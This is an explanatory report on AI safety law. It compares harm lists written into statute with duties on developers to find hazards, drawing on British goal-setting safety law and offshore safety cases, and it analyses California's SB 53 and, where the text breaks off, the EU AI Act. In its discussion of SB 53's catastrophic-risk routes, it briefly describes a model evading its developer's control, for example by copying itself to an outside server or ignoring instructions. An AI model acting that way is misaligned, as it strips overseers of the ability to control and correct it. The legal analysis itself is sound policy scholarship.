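# Requiring AI developers to identify hazards, compared with listing harms in statute

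## What is the choice between listing harms and requiring developers to find them?

Laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) require developers, the companies that build AI systems, to take steps to prevent serious harm. The people drafting such a law must decide what developers have to guard against. They can list harms in the statute, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, and require developers to guard against those. They can also require each developer to search its own models for anything that might cause harm, whether or not the statute mentions it, and to address what it finds. Many safety laws do some of both.

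The choice between listing harms and requiring developers to find them is older than AI. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide issued by ISO and IEC, two worldwide federations of standards bodies, treats it as a critical issue for people who write safety standards. Either the committee drafting the standard assesses the risk from specific, known hazards, or the manufacturer identifies the hazards itself and assesses their risk.

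In AI, the debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages severe risks from those models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of this mostly voluntary practice into legal requirements. An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives "Safety and Security Frameworks" as an alternative name for these documents.

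### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. ISO/IEC define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from IOSH, a professional body for safety practitioners, explains the difference with a wet floor. The floor is the hazard, because somebody could slip on it. Blocking it off lowers the risk but leaves the hazard, while cleaning up the spill removes both.

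In AI, a hazard may be something a model can do, something it tends to do, or a way people use it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives offensive hacking skill as an example of a capability and hallucination (false output that the model presents as fact) as an example of a tendency. It adds that the risk also depends on how a company configures a model, gives people access to it or connects it to other systems. Definitions of "hazard" vary. The standard vocabulary of risk management reserves the word for things with an inherent power to harm, such as high voltage, and uses the wider term "risk source" for things like poor data or unclear authority to decide. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as an event or activity. The broad sense is more useful for a law on AI, since a developer can overlook a dangerous use as easily as a dangerous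 skill.

Hazards and harms do not correspond one to one. A model's skill at finding software flaws could lead to a theft, a hospital shutdown or a power cut. A power cut could come from a criminal using that skill, or from an AI system that controlled part of the grid and made a mistake. A legislature that lists power cuts as a harm has therefore not identified the hazards that could cause them.

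A harm list is the set of harms, or routes to harm, that a statute names as covered by its duties. The list is closed if the duties cover only the named items, and open if those items are examples or a minimum. A hazard identification duty legally requires a company to search for the hazards of its own activity, whether or not the law names them. Lawyers call a company or person with a safety duty the "duty holder".

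British employers have a duty to identify hazards themselves. *Steps needed to manage risk* (2024), a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises them to look around the workplace and think about what may cause harm. They should consider how people work and what substances they use, check accident and ill-health records for less obvious hazards, remember maintenance and other non-routine work, and ask their staff. An earlier HSE leaflet, *Five steps to risk assessment*, includes an open drawer among its examples of hazards, along with chemicals and electricity. Such a duty can cover open drawers even if no statute mentions them.

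A great deal depends on the search for hazards, because a company can assess and reduce only the risks whose sources somebody has recognised. ISO/IEC warn that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it properly means protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm.

A developer required to identify hazards may well begin with a list, such as a published catalogue of AI risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe identifying risks either from existing catalogues or, in a more open-ended way, by questioning experts and the people a system affects. The duty matters when a hazard is missing from the catalogue, and Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier researchers that catalogues can give a misleading sense of completeness.

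### Four decisions in every safety law

"List or duty" sounds like one choice. In practice it is several, because any safety law has to settle four separate matters:

- who is covered;
- which outcomes count;
- which routes to those outcomes count;
- which controls the duty holder must put in place.

A legislature can fix any of these in the text and leave any of the last three, at least in part, to the company. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes in detail how American law does this for chemical accidents. After the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people, US regulators looked for new ways to prevent such accidents. In 1990 Congress told the Department of Labor, through its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), to list toxic, flammable, reactive and explosive chemicals. The rules that OSHA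 adopted in 1992 cover any firm that uses more than a specified amount of a listed chemical. The list therefore determines who is covered, and the rules also fix the outcome to prevent, which is accidents that hurt workers.

The law opens with a list, but each firm must then examine its own processes one by one and work out what could go wrong. It ranks the processes by factors such as their history of incidents and the number of workers an accident could affect. It then identifies ways to reduce the hazards, such as control technology, early warning systems or training, and writes operating procedures to match. The law therefore leaves it largely to the firm to identify how accidents could happen and to choose the controls.

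Other laws divide the four decisions differently. The federal safety standards for American cars number in the hundreds, and each deals with one contributor to crashes or injuries, such as lighting, braking or stability, as the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) explains in a chapter on how to classify safety rules. There the regulator has chosen the routes, and a carmaker can comply with the standards without searching for others. At the opposite end is the general duty in the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, under which employers must rid their workplaces of any "recognized" hazard that is killing or badly injuring employees, or that probably will. Congress named the outcomes and no route at all. (The word "recognized" does leave room for argument about a hazard that nobody has met before, which is an awkward gap for a new technology.)

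AI rules also mix the two approaches. SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier developers, specifies who is covered and what amount of harm and kinds of incident count, but leaves developers to set their own thresholds and safeguards (text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks that every signatory of its safety chapter must assess.

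Of the four decisions, the one about routes is the easiest to miss and probably the most important here. Suppose a statute covers any incident in which an AI model contributes to mass deaths. A developer then has to consider weapons, attacks on hospital computers, and failures that nobody has yet described. If the statute instead counts the deaths only when they come from a weapon or a cyberattack, it covers the same outcome but only by those two routes. A developer that discovers another way its model could kill people then has no obligation under the statute regarding it, however good its evidence.

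Listing harms in statute still has advantages. Developers know in advance what they must do, and the same duties apply to all of them. Elected legislators, rather than company staff, decide which dangers deserve public attention. An inspector can check what the company did about each listed harm. Requiring developers to identify hazards themselves can cover dangers the list would miss, but it gives up some of that certainty.

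### Measures, results and management

Scholars of regulation classify rules by the kind of command they contain. Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's activity into three stages, planning, acting and producing outputs, and sort rules by the stage at which they intervene.

Rules that prescribe measures apply when the firm acts. One of the National Academies' examples is a rule requiring employers to put up hazard warning signs in a set colour scheme. Inspectors can quickly see whether a firm has complied, but the firm has little freedom to do something better, and a sign prevents injury only indirectly.

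Rules that prescribe results apply to outputs. A building code may require that all occupants be able to get out within a stated time and let the architect choose between wider stairs and more doors. This works if the regulator can specify and measure the result it wants.

Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage. It requires a company to plan for and manage its own risks, without prescribing the measures. American meat inspectors, for example, traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which does little to detect microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture introduced a system called Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points. A meat or poultry plant must identify the hazards at every stage of its processing and find the points at which it can remove them or reduce them to an acceptable level. The plant sets a limit for each point, monitors it, corrects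 any problems and keeps records. Coglianese and Lazer note that official guides offer examples of hazards and responses, but the rules do not require any particular action.

A duty to identify hazards is central to most management-based regulation, but a rule that lists harms can also be management-based. Listing the harms a company must consider does not prescribe the measures it must take. OSHA's chemical rules, for example, include a list and are management-based. The National Academies' framework classifies rules by whether they concern means or ends, and also by whether they direct the firm to a single pathway to harm or to the whole problem. An order to fit a certain valve concerns a means on a single pathway. An order to analyse threats and run a safety programme also concerns means, but it covers the whole problem. General duties and liability for damage cover the whole problem too,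 and they attach penalties to the bad result itself.

The common labels obscure these differences. Some professionals say "performance-based" when they mean management-based, and management-based rules are themselves quite prescriptive, since they specify how a firm must run part of its business. Regulators also usually use more than one type. The National Academies observe that, in practice, rules requiring management systems tend to go together with rules on specific sources of risk.

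For AI in general, Cary Coglianese, one of the two scholars behind the three-stage scheme, favours management-based regulation in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Coglianese doubts that any regulator could prescribe measures, because it would have to tell firms how to design and train their algorithms. Prescribing results would require a measurable standard for how safe is safe enough. Coglianese also warns that assessments and audits can become rote paperwork over the years. The argument rests on the variety of uses for machine learning, from cancer detection to product recommendations, so it would need some adjustment for a law aimed only at the few companies with frontier models. It also leaves open whether the statute should name the harms those companies must manage.

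### Three tests

Three tests bear on that choice, and they need not all favour the same design.

Whoever names the hazards, whether a legislature, an agency or the company, needs enough expertise to do so. Coglianese and Lazer work from the assumption that a firm can generally see more easily than the government how its behaviour leads to good or bad results. Identifying a frontier model's hazards requires knowing at least what the model can do and what would happen if somebody used it in a laboratory, a bank or a power station, and the same people may not know both.

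Companies can have reasons to under-identify hazards, which means finding or recording fewer than a competent and disinterested search would. They can do this without lying, by searching only in familiar places or stopping early. Private interest sometimes favours a thorough search, since a food company that makes its customers ill will not last long. But private and public interests overlap only partly. Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms have superior knowledge, but caution that firms lack the motive to reveal it or to bear the costs of acting on it. A harm list stops a company from leaving a named item off the agenda, but does not by itself make the company test for that item properly.

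An inspector can see that a required valve is missing, but to challenge the omission of a hazard from a company's own analysis, the inspector must know that it belonged there and have the legal power to insist on its inclusion. According to the National Academies, one drawback of management-based rules is that agencies may lack the expertise to review each firm's plans. Regimes also differ in what they let outsiders see and enforce. American food inspectors can read a plant's plan and records and take their own samples. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions, and a state-authorised planner certifies each plan, but the plans stay confidential and, as Coglianese and Lazer point out, firms need not carry them out. If a statute has a closed list of harms, the legislature itself may have omitted the hazard, and a regulator who notices can do little until the list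 is amended.

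## How do goal-setting safety laws make companies find their own hazards?

Until the 1970s, British workplace safety law consisted largely of lists of precautions, which Parliament and ministers wrote for one dangerous machine, trade or substance at a time. In 1974 Britain changed to a goal-setting regime, in which the law sets a required result and the duty holder works out how to achieve it. Many other countries have since adopted versions of that regime.

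### Why the Robens Committee rejected detailed rules

The change began in May 1970, when the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the nationalised coal industry. *Safety and Health at Work* (Robens Committee, 1972) reported that about 1,000 people died at work each year and half a million suffered injuries. The death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s. But the committee found no clear trend within the 1960s, and it suspected that the traditional approach had stopped producing improvements.

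The committee's first complaint was that there was too much law. Nine groups of statutes came with nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations, and the committee thought this mass of rules encouraged people to see safety as a job for inspectors. Much of it was also out of date. One set of regulations from 1921 governed a lead-making process that nobody used any more, and the rules for chemical works dated from 1922, long before the modern petrochemical industry. Replacements came slowly. *Why Robens?* (Ashton, 2022) cites the committee's finding that factory, shop and office regulations took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and in one case took fifteen.

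The lists also had known gaps. Special statutes controlled explosives and petroleum, but not ammonium nitrate, liquefied petroleum gas, phosgene or liquid oxygen, which were widely used and at least as dangerous. Most people in the field accepted that the controls should cover these substances. A working party from several departments had been studying how to control dangerous substances since 1968, but four years later the committee knew of no firm conclusion. The government could not amend its lists in time, even though it had the expertise to name the hazards.

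More rules might not have prevented many of the remaining accidents. About four-fifths of the accidents that factories reported came from everyday causes such as falls and handling materials, and the committee heard that perhaps one in six of those involved a breach of a specific regulation. In 1966 factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months. They could attribute only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches, and they blamed most on working habits, untidy sites and human error. These figures are weaker evidence against rules than they look, because they leave out any accidents that existing rules, such as those on guarding machines, prevented. The Chief Inspector of Factories had reported for 1969 that physical safeguards were already preventing a very large number of accidents. But the figures do suggest that further rules of the same kind would have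 achieved little.

The committee concluded that Britain needed "a more effectively self-regulating system", but it still wanted Parliament to declare that every employer had a legal duty to provide a safe system of work, whether or not a specific regulation covered the matter. An inspector could then consider the whole workplace, not only the details covered by specific rules. The committee also wanted managers to look for hazards methodically, using techniques such as hazard analysis and safety audits. It thought industry still tended to wait for an accident and then patch the fault that caused it.

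The Trades Union Congress told the committee that it did not accept the case for replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care. It also wanted more inspectors and higher fines. The committee seems to have dismissed this view quickly, according to the historian Chris Sirrs, quoted by Ashton. The writer Patrick Kinnersly later called it a "dangerous myth" that accidents would disappear if everybody pulled together, according to HSM's *Lesson in safety* (2022). These critics worried about employers' motives, while Robens had more to say about attitudes and organisation than about employers who save money by leaving a danger alone.

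The committee's reasoning only partly applies to AI. Britain had hundreds of thousands of workplaces, far too many to inspect often, whereas only a few companies build frontier models. The argument about slow amendment is stronger for AI, because these models change a great deal in five years.

### The general duties of the 1974 Act

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 put most of the committee's scheme into law. Sections 2 and 3 impose duties on employers without naming any hazards. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of its employees. Section 3 imposes a similar duty towards other people the business may put at risk, such as visitors, neighbours and another firm's workers.

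Judges had already developed a duty of care in the common law, mainly through cases in which injured people sued for damages. *Unravelling the maze* (Myers, 2022), a review by former HSE staff of what became of the Robens proposals, explains that the Act turned the main principles of that duty into criminal law. Prosecutors do not have to wait for an injury. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London over poorly maintained cooling towers that could have spread the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. The prosecution had to show only a possibility of danger to the public, not that anybody had inhaled the bacteria or even that they had escaped into the air.

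The words "so far as is reasonably practicable" limit the duty. Under a test that goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 coal mine case, an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Hopkins (2012) calls this test vague in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, an Australian National University working paper, and says that courts may turn to good industry practice for guidance. An employer that falls short of that practice will have difficulty defending itself. One that follows it is usually safer, but can still lose if a better method was reasonably practicable.

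That reliance on industry practice would be awkward for frontier AI. An oil company can compare its fire protection with decades of published standards. AI developers have fewer settled practices, so a court applying the same statutory wording would have less to judge them against, at least at first.

Detailed rules remained after 1974. The Act lets ministers make regulations and provides for approved codes of practice. An employer may depart from a code, but if prosecuted, it must show that it complied with the law in another way. The old rules were repealed slowly, and from the 1980s European directives brought in new ones that were often more prescriptive than Robens had envisaged. Myers reports that a government review in 1992–93 found wide support for the Act's framework but still considered health and safety law too extensive and complicated.

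### When a company misses a hazard

Suppose a factory's risk assessment covers machinery and chemicals but omits dust that could explode. If the law required only a risk assessment, the owner might argue that carrying one out was enough. The general duty rules out that argument because it covers workers' exposure to risk, so leaving the dust out of the assessment is not in itself a defence.

Under section 40 of the Act, once the prosecution has proved that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. This reverses the usual burden of proof in a criminal trial, although the employer has to show only that its account is probably true.

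In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, explained what each side must prove. A worker had died when the dumper truck he was driving on a farm tipped over and buried him in soil. The court rejected the defendants' argument that the prosecution should have to identify the particular things they had failed to do. The Act prescribes a result, so the prosecution needs to prove only that the employer did not achieve it, and an accident at work may itself be good evidence of that. The employer must then show that it did everything reasonably practicable.

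A practical reason for putting the burden of proof on the company is that it knows which dangers its staff discussed, which precautions they considered and what those would have cost, while a prosecutor may know none of this. Coglianese and Lazer's worry that firms lack a motive to reveal what they know is less serious when a firm's silence can lead to its conviction. This arrangement departs from the ordinary presumption of innocence, but the Court of Appeal accepted it in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), partly because the defendant usually knows the relevant facts.

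The duty has a limit. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope said that the Act was concerned with material risks that any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, not with trivial or fanciful ones. An employer therefore has a good answer if nobody could have foreseen the danger, but a poor one if a competent search would have found it. Hopkins writes that an operator does not comply just by carrying out a hazard identification process if that process was plainly inadequate and missed what a reasonable operator would have found. For AI, much would depend on what courts expected a reasonable developer to have looked for.

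In practice, prosecutions often follow an accident, when the hazard the employer missed has become obvious. The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations, first made in 1992 and reissued in 1999, therefore make employers look for hazards in advance. They require a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to employees and to others whom the business affects. Employers must review the assessment if they have reason to suspect it is no longer valid, and those with five or more employees must record the significant findings. Under HSE's guidance, employers are not expected to anticipate unforeseeable risks.

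The duty to assess risks is separate from the duty to protect workers. A careful assessment does not excuse an employer that then leaves workers in avoidable danger, and an employer that never carried out an assessment has committed an offence even if its premises happen to be safe.

### The offshore safety case, step by step

Most employers keep their risk assessments to themselves unless an inspector asks for them. But for some very dangerous activities, British law requires the company to persuade a regulator that the activity is acceptably safe before it starts. The company makes this argument in a document called a safety case and supports it with evidence.

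Offshore oil and gas companies came under this requirement because of a disaster on Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers restarted a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and the fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. In 1990, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen recommended that operators submit a safety case for every installation, and that HSE take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production.

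The first safety case regulations took effect in May 1993. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) records that operators and owners submitted all 216 cases for existing installations by the deadline that November. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation without an accepted case. The rules now in force at sea are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. According to their explanatory note, a set from 2005 still applies in internal waters, such as tidal waters landward of the territorial sea.

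For a new production platform, the process begins during design. The operator notifies the regulator early enough to take account of the regulator's comments, because hazards are much easier to remove before the platform is built. For oil and gas, HSE and the Secretary of State act jointly as the regulator.

The operator must then identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, and its safety case must contain enough detail to demonstrate that it has done so. The regulations require the case to cover only what the regulator could reasonably expect it to address when the operator submits it.

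The operator then assesses how likely each major accident is and what its consequences would be, taking into account factors such as the weather and the seabed. It must also show that it has taken or will take suitable measures to control the risks, and that its management system is adequate to keep the installation within the law. An independent verifier examines the equipment that prevents major accidents or limits their effects, such as valves and fire detectors.

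The operator must submit the finished case at least six months before operation begins, unless the regulator allows less time. Operation cannot begin until the regulator has accepted the case. During the first round of assessments, HSE's specialists usually raised a concern informally and then, if necessary, in a written "issue note". They ranked these notes by severity. A level 1 issue had to be resolved before acceptance, while a level 2 issue might prevent acceptance.

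Acceptance turns the company's own plan into a legal obligation. The operator must follow the procedures in the safety case that may affect people's safety or the environment. If it is prosecuted for departing from them, it has only two defences and must prove the one it relies on. One is that following the procedure would have made people less safe and there was no time to revise the case. The other is that someone else's failure to cooperate caused the breach, even though the operator had taken every reasonable precaution.

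The operator must also keep the case up to date as the installation changes. It must review the case thoroughly at least every five years and revise it whenever appropriate, and material revisions take effect only once the regulator has accepted them. The regulator can also order revisions if it explains why each is necessary. If it does not accept the revisions the operator then submits, it can suspend the case, and the installation must stop operating. So if an operator leaves out a hazard, the regulator can tell it to add that hazard before anybody is hurt, which the general duty alone does not guarantee.

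### Five conditions for a working regime

American investigators recommended something similar for US waters after the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Hopkins wrote partly to correct American misunderstandings of the idea, such as the belief that it means abandoning fixed standards, and argues that a safety case regime needs five features:

- a framework for managing hazards, under which the company identifies major hazards and plans controls for them;
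- a requirement to make the case to the regulator, which accepts or rejects it;
- a competent, independent and well-resourced regulator;
- the involvement of the workforce;
- a general duty on the operator to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable.

By that count, the United States had the first feature and, at least onshore, workforce involvement, but lacked the other three. OSHA's chemical accident rules, for instance, don't require a regulator to approve a company's hazard analysis before the plant operates.

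Hopkins puts great weight on the regulator's competence, because a regulator without it will accept safety cases without properly examining them. The British armed forces approved a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft internally, and it missed the hazards that led to a crash in 2006. Regulators also need to visit a site and check that the controls in the safety case work, which takes people who understand how accidents happen and can talk to company risk managers as equals. Hopkins expects that a government will have to pay such staff much more than inspectors traditionally earn. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it had to recruit from the small group of people who understand frontier models.

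The wording of the general duty matters because dangerous plants usually have several layers of defence, so an accident remains unlikely even if one layer is missing. The American general duty covers only hazards that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious injury. Hopkins points out that it would be hard to show that the lack of, say, an automatic cut-out was "likely" to kill anybody while the other defences remained. Under the British wording, the regulator can simply ask whether installing the cut-out was reasonably practicable.

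In 2009 OSHA proposed $87 million in new fines against BP over its Texas City refinery, partly because older relief valves did not meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice, and that existing valves at most American refineries did not meet it either. Much of the argument concerned whether a rule applied. Hopkins argues that this kind of technical objection would not have helped BP under a duty to do everything reasonably practicable. A court might still have had to decide how much safer new valves would make the refinery and how much they would cost.

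### Where these regimes still use lists

Goal-setting law uses lists mainly to decide who must do extra work. Britain's rules on major accident hazards at chemical sites, known as COMAH, list substances and threshold quantities, much as OSHA's chemical rules do. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine comes under the rules, and one with 25 tonnes must also produce a safety report, the onshore counterpart of a safety case. The report must cover the site's major accident hazards, including ways an accident could start that no list mentions.

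A threshold is easy to check, but it can leave out a site that is dangerous for some other reason. The general duties partly cover this gap. A factory with nine tonnes of chlorine is below the threshold for the special rules, but its owner must still protect workers and neighbours so far as is reasonably practicable. A statute that listed the AI models it covers and imposed no general duty would place no similar obligation on developers of unlisted models.

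The offshore regulations list both activities and outcomes. The version in force since April 2026 applies to installations used for oil and gas, and also to those used for carbon capture and hydrogen production, which legislators had to add by amendment. The definition of a "major accident" names fires, explosions, loss of well control, releases of dangerous substances, serious structural damage and certain diving accidents. It also covers any other work-related event that kills or seriously injures five or more people on the installation or working in connection with it.

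This last item keeps the list of accidents open. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* listed helicopter collisions separately and did not mention loss of well control, whereas the 2015 definition includes loss of well control and has no separate entry for helicopter collisions. Such edits matter less than they would in a closed list, because a helicopter crash that killed five people on an installation could still count under the final item. An operator that discovers a new way for five people to die has to deal with it, even though the law does not list it.

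### What HSE found offshore

HSE's interim evaluation combined five studies. Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed managers at 21 companies, collected cost figures from the same companies, and received questionnaires from 1,102 offshore workers. HSE studied the assessment process and the change in risk. Managers were probably more candid in interviews with outside researchers, but HSE was still evaluating regulations that it enforced.

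In the study of risk, HSE added up the expected deaths at 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough numerical data. The companies' planned improvements would cut the total from four a year to 1.19, a fall of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

These were predictions from the companies' own risk calculations, and the evaluation did not compare them with actual deaths. A hazard a company had missed would have been absent from both totals. HSE also could not isolate the effect of the regulations, because companies were responding to the disaster, the Cullen report and commercial pressures as well. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence.

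Many managers said that numerical risk assessment had helped them rank risks and find some they had not known about, though others doubted the value of the overall figures it produced. The requirement for every installation to have an accepted safety case made 72% of workers more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks. But almost a quarter of workers thought that safety cases were instructions from HSE, and more than a fifth believed that HSE wrote them, so some workers did not understand that companies were responsible for finding their own hazards.

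Compliance cost the industry an estimated £1.2–1.4 billion up to the end of 1995, near the bottom of HSE's forecast range. HSE had projected larger benefits, but over 15 years, and companies could quantify few of them so early.

Later evidence has not settled whether safety cases prevent disasters. A 2006 study for HSE of the COMAH rules for chemical sites found no direct evidence that the rules were reducing the risk of major accidents. The researchers had not expected to find any, because such accidents are too rare for reliable statistics. Hopkins, who reports this study, relies instead on expert opinion, including a former regulator's account of better understanding and oversight. Such opinion has some value, but people who have spent years building a system are not its most neutral judges. An AI law meant to prevent catastrophic accidents would be hard to evaluate statistically for the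 same reason.

### The paperwork criticism

Some people in the offshore industry complained that safety cases had produced a lot of paperwork without really improving safety. Many managers found the process too bureaucratic, particularly for smaller companies. One objected to writing separate cases for identically designed installations.

HSE's own figures partly support this complaint. By March 1995 its assessors had sent companies 13 issue notes at level 1 and 575 at level 2. HSE examined the responses in a limited number of cases and found that about 10% of notes had led to tangible improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to management systems. Around 45% had led the company to clarify its argument, and the other 45% had led it to supply extra information.

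HSE replied that counting changes after submission misses most of the effect. A company that knows specialists will examine its case has a reason to search properly for hazards and fix problems before submitting it. One manager said the regulations had "forced us to go back to first principles". Some of the changes after submission were also substantial, costing up to about £8 million, and they included more rigorous hazard identification as well as new equipment.

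The reply is plausible but hard to test, and HSE admitted that the indirect effect was not easy to quantify. It also depends on companies expecting somebody to read the safety case critically. If they stop expecting that, they can produce a convincing document without looking hard for hazards.

HSE had faced a smaller version of this problem after 1974, when the new Act required employers to write a safety policy. According to Myers, businesses asked for a template, and HSE at first resisted because it thought the value was in thinking the policy through and feared that firms would cut and paste. It later issued guidance, mainly to help small and medium-sized firms.

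## What do the Californian and European AI rules fix, and what do they leave to developers?

California and the European Union (EU) did not copy the British general duty in their rules for frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires developers to manage catastrophic risk, but a risk counts as catastrophic only if the harm would come about in one of three listed ways. The EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how a company can look for them. Both laws let companies choose most of their own safeguards, and differ much more in which risks a company has to look for.

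Both laws use numerical thresholds to decide which companies they cover, as Britain's COMAH rules do with tonnes of chlorine. SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, is capable enough to pose systemic risk, whatever the company's revenue.

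### California's three routes

The text of SB 53 in AGORA defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of that harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- it gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
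- it acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet the severity threshold and fit one of the three descriptions. An accident that killed 10,000 people would fall outside the definition if the model had done none of the things described.

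The weapons route covers help that a model gives to people, but the second route covers only what a model does more or less by itself. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find flaws in a power company's network and write the attack software, while a gang member approves each step. That attack probably involved meaningful human intervention, so the second route would not cover it, even though the legislature listed AI-enabled hacking as a concern in its findings. The statute does not define "meaningful", and a court might decide that supervision by a criminal does not qualify.

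The list of crimes is short too. It includes murder and theft but not manslaughter or arson. The third route is the widest, because it applies whatever the model does after evading control. A model that copies itself to an outside server has clearly evaded control, but it is harder to decide whether one that ignores an instruction halfway through a long task has done so.

SB 53 excludes risk from information that people could find in a substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model. It also excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software without contributing materially to it. The exclusion for public information matters most for weapons. If a model only repeats a published recipe, the resulting risk does not count. The exclusion probably would not apply to a model that gathers scattered facts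 from many papers and corrects the user's mistakes, because no single public source does that. The developer is the first to judge whether the exclusion applies.

The definition also excludes outcomes such as a rigged election or discrimination against millions of job applicants, unless they lead, by one of the three routes, to deaths, injuries or property losses on the required scale. Property includes intangible property, so stolen data or digital money can count towards the $1 billion. Harm that builds up one person at a time may not count either, since a series of suicides among a chatbot's users over a year, for example, would be hard to describe as a single incident.

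There are reasonable arguments for a narrow definition. In its findings, the legislature said it wanted to track serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Medical and product-safety law already deals with many ordinary errors, so a frontier statute can focus on dangers that older laws were not written for.

SB 1047, an earlier and broader Californian bill, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of "critical harm". Its list of critical harms ended with a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave precise instructions, even if a human carried them out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which became law a year later, contains neither the general duty of care nor the catch-all.

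### What Californian developers write for themselves

Within this closed definition, SB 53 leaves a great deal open. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in force since January 2026, requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

- incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
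- setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
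- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing the company so that it carries out these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models.

None of the ten items requires developers to look for hazards outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The thresholds come closest, because a developer can hardly set one without asking what its model might do. But they concern only whether a capability could pose a *catastrophic* risk, which the definition limits to the three routes. The item on internal use mentions models that get around oversight, but the third route already covers that. The item on incidents concerns events that have already happened.

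The word "approaches" gives developers further room. A company could describe its approach to third parties by writing that it uses outside assessors when it thinks they would be useful. SB 53 does not specify how many assessors there should be, what they should test or how good their work must be, but it does require the company to keep to what it wrote.

A Californian framework takes effect without an agency accepting it, unlike a British offshore safety case. A developer that makes detailed promises takes on more legal obligations than one that writes in general terms, and no official can reject the vaguer framework.

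A developer could still take on a duty to identify hazards through the item on standards, if its framework promised to follow a recognised standard that required an open-ended search for hazards. But SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for managing *catastrophic* risks, so a developer that added a chapter on medical errors could argue that the chapter was not legally part of the framework and that it was free to ignore the promises made there.

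The statute's other disclosure duties are similar in scope. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it follows its framework. A company that did not disclose a deadly hazard outside the three routes would not normally breach any of these rules.

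SB 53 requires regular review of whom the law covers, but not of the harms it lists. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider, for example, whether outsiders could verify that a model meets the definition. The legislature evidently expected the number of computing operations used to define a frontier model to become outdated, but it did not require a similar review of the definition of "catastrophic risk", which lists the routes to harm. The department's recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass an amendment to adopt them.

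### The two tracks of the European code

Article 55 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, sets the binding European duty. Providers, the Act's word for companies that put models on the market, must evaluate any general-purpose model with systemic risk, and must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources". A safety engineer would call those sources hazards, so the article requires providers to identify hazards, but it does not prescribe a method.

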